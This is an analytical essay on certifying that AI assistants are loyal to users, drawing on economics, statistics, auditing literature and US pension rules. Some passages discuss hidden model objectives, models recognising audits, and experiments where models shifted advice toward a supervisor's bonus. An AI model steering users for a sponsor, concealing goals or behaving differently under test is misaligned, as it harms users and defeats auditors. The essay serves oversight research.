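# Third-party certification that an AI system has no conflict of interest with its user

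## What it would mean to certify that an assistant is loyal to its user

People ask AI assistants which product to buy, which insurer to choose and where to invest. The companies that run these assistants can earn money from the answers through advertising, commissions or sales of their own products. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that an assistant currently owes its user no fiduciary duty (the duty of a trustee or lawyer to put the client first) and could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge. One possible remedy is third-party certification, in which an independent body examines the assistant and states publicly that it meets a standard of loyalty. A loyal assistant gives the advice that is best for the user, regardless of what its developer or deployer would gain from other advice. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers the assistant to users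 and earns from it. Sometimes one company does both.

### A savings account and a commission

Suppose a user has $20,000 to put away for a year and asks the assistant in a budgeting app which bank to choose. The app's owner, the deployer, rents the model from a developer. Bank A pays the deployer nothing, and Bank B pays it $100 for each account users open through the app.

The conflict of interest exists from the day Bank B signs that contract, even before the assistant has answered anyone. The US National Academies define a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest (here, the $100) will unduly influence judgment about a primary one (the user's savings).

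Steering is a change in the recommendation caused by the deployer's or a sponsor's interest, and harm is the user's loss. A conflict of interest, steering and harm do not always occur together. If Bank B pays 4.2% and Bank A 4.0%, an assistant that only compares rates names Bank B, as it would have without the commission, so there is a conflict but no steering or harm. If the rates are swapped and the assistant still names Bank B because of the commission, it has steered the user and cost them $40 over the year. If both banks pay 4.1% on the same terms, the commission can determine which bank the assistant names without costing the user anything. An assistant that misreads a rate table can cause harm with no commission involved.

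US mortgage rules draw similar lines. According to the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities*, a loan originator may not steer a borrower toward a loan that pays the originator more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. This rule allows steering that does no harm. Another rule limits the incentive itself by prohibiting pay that depends on the terms of the loan, apart from the amount lent.

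A conflict of interest matters even when the advice is good. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in the basis for her decision. Good advice also may not last, because rates change and the deployer keeps adjusting the assistant under the same commission. The user never sees the answer the assistant would have given without the contract, and so cannot tell whether good advice came from loyalty or luck.

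### Three things a certificate could cover

In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, an assessor demonstrates that something fulfils a stated requirement. "Loyal" is too vague to be such a requirement, so somebody has to turn it into one about incentives, behaviour or objectives. Each kind of requirement needs its own evidence.

An incentive certificate would cover who pays whom, and for what. For the savings app, it might require that nobody who controls the assistant earns more when the user picks one bank over another. The evidence would be contracts, payment records and staff bonus targets, which accountants routinely examine. The requirement needs careful wording. If every bank paid the same $100, the deployer would have no reason to favour one bank over another, but it would still lose money whenever the assistant told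 a user to pay off a credit card instead.

A behaviour certificate would cover what the assistant recommends in tests. The natural instrument is a paired test: the tester runs the same request twice, with and without the commercial interest, and puts any difference down to that interest. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in just this way, as a difference between two probabilities:

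$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here *x* is the product (Bank B), *u* is the user's preferences, *c* is the conversation, *π* is the commercial intervention and *do(∅)* is no intervention. If the assistant names Bank B in 45 of 100 runs with the commission in force and in 30 of 100 without it, the influence is 15 percentage points.

A result of zero is evidence against steering on the requests tested. It is not evidence that the advice is good, since the assistant may do equally badly in both runs. A certificate that promised the best advice would also need an agreed answer key, which is feasible for a one-year deposit but much harder for retirement planning. Qiu and Mei give the example of an answer that subtly favours actively managed funds over index funds. Every sentence in such an answer can be true while the bias lies in what it emphasises and omits.

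A certificate of an assistant's objectives would cover what training and instructions make it pursue. The evidence would be training data, the signals that training rewarded, the deployer's instructions and, more ambitiously, measurements inside the model. This evidence could reveal a hidden objective, meaning a goal that training put into the model and that the model does not disclose. Tests might miss it because they cover only the requests that somebody thought to run. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system with other objectives may still look helpful, because helpfulness serves those objectives, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable.

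Passing on one count implies little about the others. As Lange observes, a deployer can correct its assistant's biased answers while keeping both the interest that biased them and the power to bias them again. Lange's remedies, taken from the law of trustees, are to eliminate a conflict where possible, neutralise it where not, and stop the activity if neither works. A certificate about incentives would confirm that the conflict had been eliminated, while evidence about behaviour or objectives could only support a claim that it had been neutralised. Lange thinks neutralising a conflict is harder for assistants than for human financial advisers, because training often optimises the same engagement figures that the company profits from.

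### Where a commercial interest can enter

The $100 has to reach the answer somehow. There are at least five routes, and they have different owners.

| Place | Who controls it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, and the deployer if it trains the model further | Only the resulting answers |
| System prompt | The deployer, within limits that the developer sets | Usually nothing |
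| Search results and tools | The deployer, its data suppliers, and anyone who publishes a page that the assistant reads | Sources, where the assistant cites them, but seldom the ranking or the options left out |
| Advertisement selection | The deployer or an advertising network | Labelled advertisements, but not the rules that picked them |
| Screen design | The deployer | Nearly everything, though different users may get different versions |

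Training adjusts a model until its outputs score well on some measure, and commercial interests can influence the choice of measure. Lange sees a conflict in metrics tied to retention or revenue, but not in signals that track the user's benefit, and treats satisfaction ratings as an imperfect stand-in for that benefit. If the savings app trained its model further on which answers led users to open accounts at Bank B, the preference would be stored in the model's numerical weights and would not appear in any text. The paired test would no longer work, because deleting a sentence from the prompt would not remove the preference. The tester would need to compare the model with a second one trained without the reward.

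The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions to the model, which the user usually never sees. If it told the model to prefer Bank B, an auditor who obtained the text would spot the instruction. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested a subtler kind of prompt. They asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut research or marketing spending, and varied two sentences of the system prompt to say that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The prompt required objectivity and never instructed the model to favour anyone. A separate document showed that the chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended on an income target.

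When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive raised the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor. This gap is only suggestive (p = 0.065, one-sided). Three of the eight models showed no significant positive shift, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A follow-up on four of the models is more convincing. The shift was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. An auditor who searched those prompts for an instruction to favour someone would not have found one.

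Before answering, an assistant often fetches web pages or calls another company's service. If the savings app takes its rates from a comparison service that lists only banks paying commission, Bank A will never appear, even if the model ranks the list perfectly. Qiu and Mei call this foreclosure. Their example is a travel assistant that queries Expedia and never Booking.com, a choice the user does not see. Parties with no contract can also interfere. In an experiment that Qiu and Mei cite, manipulated web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera. An incentive certificate would not cover this, since the deployer earned nothing from it.

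The software that selects advertisements is the most visible route for commercial influence, at least while the large assistants keep labelled advertisements separate from the answer. It also influences the advice itself if its choices feed back into the text that the model writes. Screen design can steer the user without changing the text. For example, the assistant can present two banks fairly while the app puts an "Open account" button beside only one of them, or suggests a follow-up question that leads to that bank.

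A certificate for the model alone would therefore not cover most of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing the leading developers, deliberately excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models. It adds that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited, so the budgeting app would need both audits.

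### Who certifies, and on whom the certifier depends

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils stated requirements. Certification is a third party's statement that it does fulfil them. The statement has a defined scope, the issuer can suspend or withdraw it, and it carries no legal guarantee of its own. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. A consumer association is therefore a second party, and so is a regulator enforcing consumer-protection law. An outside consultant who works under the provider's control counts as a first party, as the provider does.

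A certificate for a product that changes this often needs a clearly defined scope. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the model version, configuration and deployment route it is based on, and to lapse when any of these changes materially. For the savings app, the list would also have to include the commission contracts, because a new deal with Bank C should void the certificate even if the software hasn't changed.

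ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, or freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, or freedom from bias about the result. A certifier that nobody controls can still favor the company, most obviously for money. Brundage and colleagues say that the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, but that this is not enough because the auditor may expect future work to depend on them. They note that auditors elsewhere treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to independence. There are so few leading AI developers to audit that specialist firms could struggle to stay below that threshold.

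Letting a company pick its own certifier also creates dependence, because the company can pick the one most likely to approve, a practice known as certifier shopping. Auditors also need the company's permission to see prompts, logs and training records, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that firms are reluctant to give it. An auditor who will need the same permission next year has a reason to soften their criticism.

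*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) turns these worries into a scale for grading audits. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate firm that the audited company hires and pays gets 2, which is where the paper places most third-party audits of algorithms today. Only an auditor whom another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. The paper grades two other properties the same way: whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and whether the company could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator's appointee therefore scores 0, "however impressive its mandate", if the appointee checks the assistant with the same model the assistant runs on and relies on the assistant's account of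 itself. Nobody has tested this rule on real audits, but the reasoning is sound, because a company seeking an undeserved pass needs only one weak point.

Much of the literature does not reach grade 2. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of how AI systems fit together, found that most had no external, independent auditor, over half did not specify who the auditor was, and about two-thirds were concepts or proposals.

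### Whether a language model has an objective

Certifying an assistant's objective presupposes that it has one. In the plainest sense it does, because people trained the model to score well on some measure and then gave it instructions. Both steps leave records that an auditor can read without any theory of machine minds. But those records show what the company aimed at, and training can produce a model with a different objective.

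Some researchers therefore define goals through behaviour. Under one such definition, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal predicts its choices well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that too many goals fit the same choices. A mouse heading for some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Similarly, the savings assistant's goal could be "name the best account" or "name the best account, but name Bank B if it is within a tenth of a point of the best". Both goals predict the same answers on every test where Bank B leads or trails by more than that. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that observers can usually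 guess what an animal is after and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in plain conversation it takes no actions that they could compare with its words.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They count an internal state as a goal if it forms before the action, can be carried out in different ways, and lasts throughout the action. In a coding model, they found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose combined output encodes the next step of a programming task. Three tokens (word fragments) before the model began to write that step, they could decode it into words about 90% of the time. When they transplanted the encoding into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation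 in up to 96% of cases.

So something inside the model does precede and drive what it writes, but this is far from showing a standing preference for a bank. These states concern single steps in short programs, and the model appears to rebuild them continually by rereading the task in its prompt. If advice works the same way, an auditor needs the exact prompt the model had when the user asked, not a sample copy from the deployer's files.

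Some prefer to speak only of behaviour. For example, So and Imas use "loyalty capture" to mean a shift in recommendations, and they make no claim about intent. A certifier who took this approach would lose little useful evidence when assessing advice on one-year deposits, where tests are easy to run and the right answer is easy to establish. They would lose more when assessing retirement advice, where testers can try only a small fraction of the possible conversations and the records of training and instructions are among the few sources of evidence about the rest.

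## What tests and paid certifiers can show in theory

Suppose a certifier asks the budgeting app 3,000 savings questions and never catches it recommending Bank B to someone who would do better at Bank A. The certifier can easily use this result to calculate an upper limit on how often the app steers its users.

### What a clean record rules out

If the app steers a fraction *p* of its answers, the chance that *n* independent random tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on *p*:

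$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The upper bound on the steering rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any steering rate above this bound, the tests would have caught at least one case more than 95% of the time. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. If 1.2 billion people each asked one such question, a 0.1% rate would mean 1.2 million steered answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

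The bound applies to the average over all conversations, but steering may be concentrated in a few. Suppose the app favours Bank B only when the user mentions both an inheritance and a recent divorce, which happens in 1 of 100,000 conversations. The 3,000 tests have about a 3% chance of including even one such conversation, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 tests. A certifier who suspects that mentioning an inheritance triggers the steering can test those conversations specifically, which needs far fewer tests. But the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to those tests because they don't represent ordinary use.

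So far a tester could mark a single answer as steered. Where both banks are reasonable choices, no single answer is a failure, and steering appears only as a difference in rates between the two halves of a paired test. The usual formula for the number of runs in each half, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

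Distinguishing a 51% recommendation rate from a 50% rate takes about 39,000 runs in each half of the test. A large gap takes far fewer. If the system mentions Bank B in 45 of 100 runs in one half and 30 of 100 in the other, the difference is statistically significant, although the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 percentage points.

A deployer might well want a shift of one percentage point. Over 1.2 billion questions, it would produce 12 million extra mentions of Bank B, and if one in a hundred led to a new account, the $100 commissions would total $12 million. Each run costs little, so a certifier could feasibly do 78,000 for one type of question, but it would have to repeat them for other types of question, each new sponsor and each new version of the app.

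### Two objectives that give the same answers

Two objectives can fit all the data equally well, a difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard raised about goals. More tests of the same kind cannot solve this identification problem. For example, the savings app might name the best account until some bank offers its maker more than $500 per customer, and then name that bank. As long as no bank offers that much, the app gives the same answers as a loyal app to every user and in every test that reflects current contracts.

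A tester could invent a $500 sponsor and see how the system responds. But no finite list of tests can rule out a disloyal objective that affects the system's behavior only in a case not on the list. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

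The right assumption can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the certifier knew that the app always named Bank B when it trailed by less than some fixed threshold between zero and one percentage point. Each test could then halve the threshold's possible range, and ten tests would locate it to within a thousandth of a point. A certifier can't assume such a simple rule for a language model, whose answer may depend on any word in the conversation. Researchers have trained hidden objectives into models to see whether auditors can find them, but the auditors' success depends on their methods and access.

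### Whether a program could check loyalty

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what a certifier can establish by having one program analyse another instead of sampling. For any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

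No algorithm can correctly determine whether any given assistant is loyal. For any program *P*, we can build an assistant that normally gives loyal advice but first runs *P* from the start, before each answer, for as many steps as there are words in the conversation. If *P* finishes in that time, the assistant names the sponsor. This assistant is loyal in every possible conversation exactly when *P* never finishes. We could therefore use a universal loyalty checker to determine whether any given program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

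This result is weaker than it may sound, because its proof assumes conversations of unlimited length and a checker that must handle every program without ever answering "don't know". Real assistants accept a limited amount of text, so someone could in principle try every input, but in practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token questions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is loyal.

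The best reply is to build systems that people can check. The budgeting app could leave the ranking to a short program that receives interest rates, fees and terms but not commissions. An engineer could prove that this program's output does not depend on who pays, and the language model would only explain the result. The proof would not cover a supplier that leaves banks out of the data, or a model that undersells the top-ranked account. It is also hard to see what the short program would be for retirement advice, where much of the work is finding out what the user wants.

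### What more access would add

Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access from two stronger kinds. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

They argue against relying on black-box tests because testers have to guess which inputs matter, and such tests have proved unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss. Testers also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model why it chose Bank B is not a reliable check either, because the reasons language models give often differ from what produced the answer. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to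 an input would push the model towards a failure, which is usually more efficient than searching blindly.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to illustrate the advantage of examining a model's internal activity. Black-box testers can only collect examples in which the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. It would be stronger evidence against sycophancy if a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal. An auditor of the savings app could similarly look for internal signs of which bank pays a commission. But finding none would be weaker evidence here, because a model whose training rewarded it for naming Bank B can favour that bank without representing the commission. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models was still an open challenge.

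*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and testers can easily repeat their queries. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong if the system can recognise a test or the auditor receives a different version. The two papers are compatible on the main question, because black-box tests can be necessary without being enough. For testing loyalty, outside-the-box records look like the most valuable addition. A training document showing that the deployer rewarded account openings at Bank B would be stronger evidence than many thousands of test runs, provided the deployer hands it over.

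### What a certifier gains by revealing little

All of this assumes the certifier wants to find steering and report it. Certifiers are often businesses, and economists have modelled what such a business would choose to reveal.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models markets in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers do not. A certifier can discover the quality and chooses how much to publish about it. Lizzeri shows that, in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality passes a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

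Suppose, for example, that products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. The certifier gives all of them the same badge, which reveals nothing about their value, and buyers assume that any product without one is worthless. A product with a badge then sells for the average value, $50, so every seller will pay up to $50 for one. If the certifier published exact values instead, the best it could do is charge $50, which only the better half of sellers would pay. It would then earn an average of $25 per seller, half as much as it earns from the uninformative badge.

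The result depends on the certifier being a monopoly and on buyers assuming the worst when a badge is missing. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal all the information they have. The model also assumes an honest certifier, whose badge is true but uninformative. A loyalty certificate that every large assistant holds might be equally uninformative, and it would give a deployer little reason to make its assistant more loyal than the minimum.

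In later models, the certifier's profit still conflicts with informing the market. In *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2022), the certifier chooses the test that guarantees it the most revenue. That test is noisy and has a continuous range of scores, even though an accurate test is available. Asseyer and Weksler likewise find that the test a certifier prefers informs the market less than the one a regulator would choose.

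Charging users instead of companies may not solve the problem. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when the seller pays, buyers can infer from a missing certificate that the seller may have something to hide. When the buyer pays, a missing certificate doesn't support that inference, and the certifier has an incentive to keep the market opaque.

### Shopping for a pass

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that the certifier is honest. In its model, a company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating, and the company pays only if it decides to publish that rating. Some investors understand these incentives. Other, "trusting" investors take a published rating at face value and do not become suspicious when no rating is published.

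A rating agency inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. Suppose a loyalty certifier earns $200,000 for a pass and would lose $5 million in future business if a false pass were exposed. With a 3% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $150,000, so the false pass is profitable. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the fee. Inflation is more likely when customers are more trusting, because a good rating can then command a higher fee, and when the client brings repeat business.

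Reputation probably protects users of AI assistants less than it protects investors in this model. Bolton and colleagues assume that when an investment defaults, everyone can tell whether the agency lied, an assumption they describe as somewhat extreme. A default is at least public, but a user who put $20,000 in the second-best account may never find out that a better one was available.

Honest certifiers do not solve the problem if companies can choose among their reports, a practice called certifier shopping. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes a disloyal assistant 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The assistant's deployer has a 36% chance of getting at least one pass if it consults two certifiers, and a 67% chance if it consults five. In the model, two truthful agencies therefore produce a worse outcome than one truthful agency, but a better outcome than a single agency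 that inflates its reports.

Competition between certifiers helps buyers in Lizzeri's model, but competition between rating agencies can hurt investors in Bolton and colleagues' model. Much of the difference arises because Lizzeri's buyers treat missing information as bad news, while trusting investors ignore it. Most people choosing a savings account through an app seem closer to the trusting investors, since they are unlikely to know which certificates the app could have obtained.

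Bolton and colleagues consider combining two remedies. The company pays before the agency reaches a result, which removes the reward for inflating ratings, and the agency must publish every rating it produces, which removes the benefit of shopping for a better one. In the basic model, this combination achieves the best possible outcome. But an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully, so they add oversight of its methods. A field experiment on auditors has since tested payment rules of this general kind.

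### Advisers on commission

A certificate has to counter whatever the commission does to the advice in the first place. In Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, two firms sell through an adviser who knows more than the customer about which product suits them. The adviser earns commissions and also cares about suitability, whether for reasons of conscience, reputation or liability. Let *q* be the probability that product A is the better match, *w* the amount that a suitable sale is worth to the adviser over an unsuitable one, and *t<sub>A</sub>* and *t<sub>B</sub>* the commissions. The adviser recommends A when:

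$$q \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t_B - t_A}{2w}$$

If B pays $100, A pays nothing and *w* is $500, the adviser recommends A only when it is at least 60% likely to be the better match. If *w* falls to $200, the threshold rises to 75%. When the firms are equally efficient, competition leads them to pay equal commissions, and the bias disappears.

A firm with lower costs pays advisers higher commissions and sells more, which can improve efficiency. Compulsory disclosure reduces all commissions, but the more efficient firm's fall further. Disclosure therefore lowers efficiency when the adviser cares a lot about whether the product suits the customer, and raises it when the adviser cares little. Ottaviani makes the latter point in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, saying that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

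These results all depend on *w*, the weight an adviser puts on giving suitable advice. An AI assistant has no licence or conscience, so the deployer has to build this weight in. The deployer will be more willing to do so if it is penalised for bad advice. Inderst and Ottaviani show that fines or the threat of losing a licence can provide this incentive. A certificate that the certifier really would withdraw could do the same.

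Equal commissions can still bias advice. *When Liability is Not Enough* (2022) finds that bonus-like pay does this even when the competing firms are identical, because each recommendation affects how much the next one is worth. For example, if two banks each pay an app $10,000 for every hundredth account, and Bank B has reached 99 while Bank A is far from 100, the next user is worth $10,000 at Bank B and very little at Bank A. A certificate about incentives would therefore need to cover the whole payment schedule.

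*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) presents a related model of why advice so often appears to be free. The adviser must work to learn what suits the customer, and customers may be wary of commissions or naive about them. If all customers are naive, they pay nothing upfront, and the adviser earns only commissions, which customers fund through higher product prices. Banning commissions then helps customers. If they are wary, a ban can backfire, because commissions also motivate the adviser to find out whether a specialised product fits. The argument against a ban seems weaker for software that can compare another hundred accounts for a few cents, though somebody still has to pay to build it.

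### Why a disclosure notice may not be enough

In the 2010 model, even a general warning would be enough if it made naive customers wary. A notice such as "we earn a commission from some banks" is much cheaper than a certificate. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence against relying on such a notice.

Cain describes the full experiment in the dissertation version of *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate, earning more the closer they came to the true value. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate, while the others earned more when the estimates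 were too high. Only some of the estimators advised by the second group knew about this incentive.

| | Advisers gain from accuracy | Advisers gain from high estimates, undisclosed | Advisers gain from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
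| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

The evidence that disclosure harms estimators is weaker than the evidence that it affects advisers. The drop in estimators' earnings just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Participants also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and real house prices, avoided much of this problem. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. A later replication again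 found that disclosure made advice more biased, but it found little or no effect on how people used the advice. The combined data still showed them losing money.

Other experiments suggest when disclosure works better. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers saw the norm as putting clients first, and increased it where they saw the norm as looking after themselves. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that disclosure could make advice worse, and concluded that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable results often come from laboratory set-ups that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious.

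We can't assume that a notice on the screen makes a language model feel licensed to mislead. But a deployer that tunes its app to maximise account openings could still reproduce the exaggeration, if stronger recommendations win back users whom the notice put off. The users' side of the problem carries over more directly. A notice about commissions doesn't tell users how much to discount the advice, if at all. A paired test can at least measure how much the advice shifts.

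## Certified advice software under United States financial rules

In 2006, the US Congress allowed financial firms with a conflict of interest to advise retirement savers through software, as long as an independent expert certified the software first. This is the closest precedent for a loyalty certificate. The software was much simpler than a language model. It took facts such as a saver's age and tolerance for risk, and divided the saver's money among the funds in a retirement plan.

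Congress had to write an exception because the main federal law on workplace pensions, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), bans some good advice as well as bad advice. Anyone paid to advise on a plan's investments is a fiduciary, and fiduciaries may not use that position to earn extra fees for themselves or their affiliates. A fund company therefore could not advise workers to buy its own funds if this brought in more fees, even when those funds were the best available. The tax code applies a similar ban to individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people hold outside an employer's plan.

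### The SunAmerica opinion

The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, had already accepted one way around the ban. In December 2001, it issued an advisory opinion to SunAmerica, a financial company that wanted to offer advice in plans that held SunAmerica funds. An outside financial expert would design the method for dividing savings and control the program that applied it. SunAmerica would have no say in the recommendations, and the expert's pay would not depend on which funds savers bought. The Department concluded that SunAmerica would not be using its position to earn the extra fees.

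An exemption in the Pension Protection Act of 2006 lets the conflicted firm build and run the model itself, and the independent expert only checks it. For the savings app, this would let the app's owner write the program that ranks banks and have an outsider inspect it, whereas under the SunAmerica approach an outsider would write it. The inspector has a harder job than the designer, who knows what went into the program.

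Congress left the older approach available. Senator Mike Enzi, who chaired the committee that drafted the law, told the Senate that its members meant to keep the SunAmerica opinion intact.

### Five years to a final rule

The Act let conflicted advisers use either the certified computer model or fee levelling, under which an adviser's pay may not vary with the investments a saver picks. Fee levelling resembles an incentive certificate. The Department counts bonuses, promotions, gifts and trips as pay, but it declined to extend the requirement to the adviser's affiliates. A parent company can earn more from some funds than from others, as long as it gives the adviser no reason to favour them. Advisers may also receive equal commissions on every fund, although these still reward them for recommending that the saver buy something.

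The Department published its first final rule on 21 January 2009. It added its own exemption, which would have let advisers supplement a model's results with personal advice that differed from them. Commenters doubted that the exemption's conditions would sufficiently limit advisers' conflicts of interest. The Department postponed the rule several times and withdrew it that November, more because of this concern about advice outside the certified model than because of objections to certification itself.

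A new proposal in March 2010 drew 74 comment letters. The Department of Labor's final rule, *Investment Advice* (2011), dropped the extra exemption and took effect on 27 December 2011. A firm that relies on the computer-model option may give only the advice the model generates.

### What the model must do

The rule requires the model to apply "generally accepted investment theories", account for fees, and use objective criteria. It must also request details such as savers' age, other assets and risk tolerance, and use whatever they choose to provide. The main loyalty requirement is that the model must not "inappropriately favor" the adviser's own investment options, or options that may generate more income for the adviser or its close business partners.

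The statute required a model that "is not biased" towards the adviser's investments. The word "inappropriately" in the rule allows a model to favour the adviser's funds if there is a good reason to, such as low fees, and the certifier has to decide what counts as a good reason. The rule doesn't require a paired test. Such a test could also miss the most likely kind of bias, in which the model doesn't use payments as an input but its designer chose criteria that the adviser's funds happen to meet.

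An adviser whose own funds have done well for five years could favor them by building a model that gives great weight to recent returns. The 2010 proposal tried to prevent this with a rule about funds in the same asset class, such as shares in large US companies. A model could not inappropriately prefer one of these funds to another because of a factor that nobody could count on to last. The Department explained that differences in fees are likely to persist, while differences in past returns are less likely to.

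Several commenters objected that fees might be the only factor to satisfy the provision, which would then favour index funds over funds whose managers pick investments. Others supported the provision because they expected conflicted advisers to misuse past returns. The Department agreed with the critics that models should be free to consider past performance. It cited research on fund managers, including a study by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French in which about 10% of managers beat chance before fees and about 1% after fees. The final text requires only that a model "appropriately weight" the factors it uses to estimate returns.

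That change made the certifier's work less definite. Under the proposed test, a certifier could have used data to check whether a factor persists, but applying the word "appropriately" requires an opinion. The proposed test might have excluded some useful information, but it would have been harder for an adviser to design around.

The rule also requires a model to consider every investment the plan offers, except annuities (which convert savings into a guaranteed income) and anything the saver asks to leave out. The Department had proposed to exempt employer stock and funds that adjust their mix as the saver ages, but decided that software could handle both. For IRAs, where the range of possible investments is almost unlimited, a model may limit its buy recommendations to what the account provider sells, if the saver knows about the limit in advance. A provider that sells few investments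 can therefore have a certified model that would never mention a better fund sold elsewhere.

### The certifier and the certificate

An adviser must obtain a written certificate from an "eligible investment expert" before using the model. If the adviser then modifies the model in a way that may affect compliance, it needs a new certificate before using the new version. Many edits to an AI assistant's system prompt would count as such modifications.

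The expert must not have developed the model and must not have a material affiliation or material contract with the adviser. Owning 5% of the other firm counts as a material affiliation. A contract is material if the payments exceed 10% of the recipient's annual gross revenue. An expert with annual gross revenue of $3 million could therefore accept up to $300,000 a year from one adviser, including payment for unrelated services.

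This test limits a certifier's dependence on any single client, but not on the industry. A certifier that received 10% of its revenue from each of ten clients would pass, even if all ten were advisers whose models it certified. Each adviser would know how the certifier had treated the others, and the certifier could lose future business from all of them if it became known for strictness.

The certificate must describe the expert's methods and explain how they showed that the model complied. It must also disclose any limits that anyone placed on the choice or use of those methods, state that qualified people did the work, and carry the expert's signature. The same disclosure of limits could be useful in a loyalty certificate. If a deployer refused to show its system prompt or allowed tests only through the public app, the certificate would have to disclose this.

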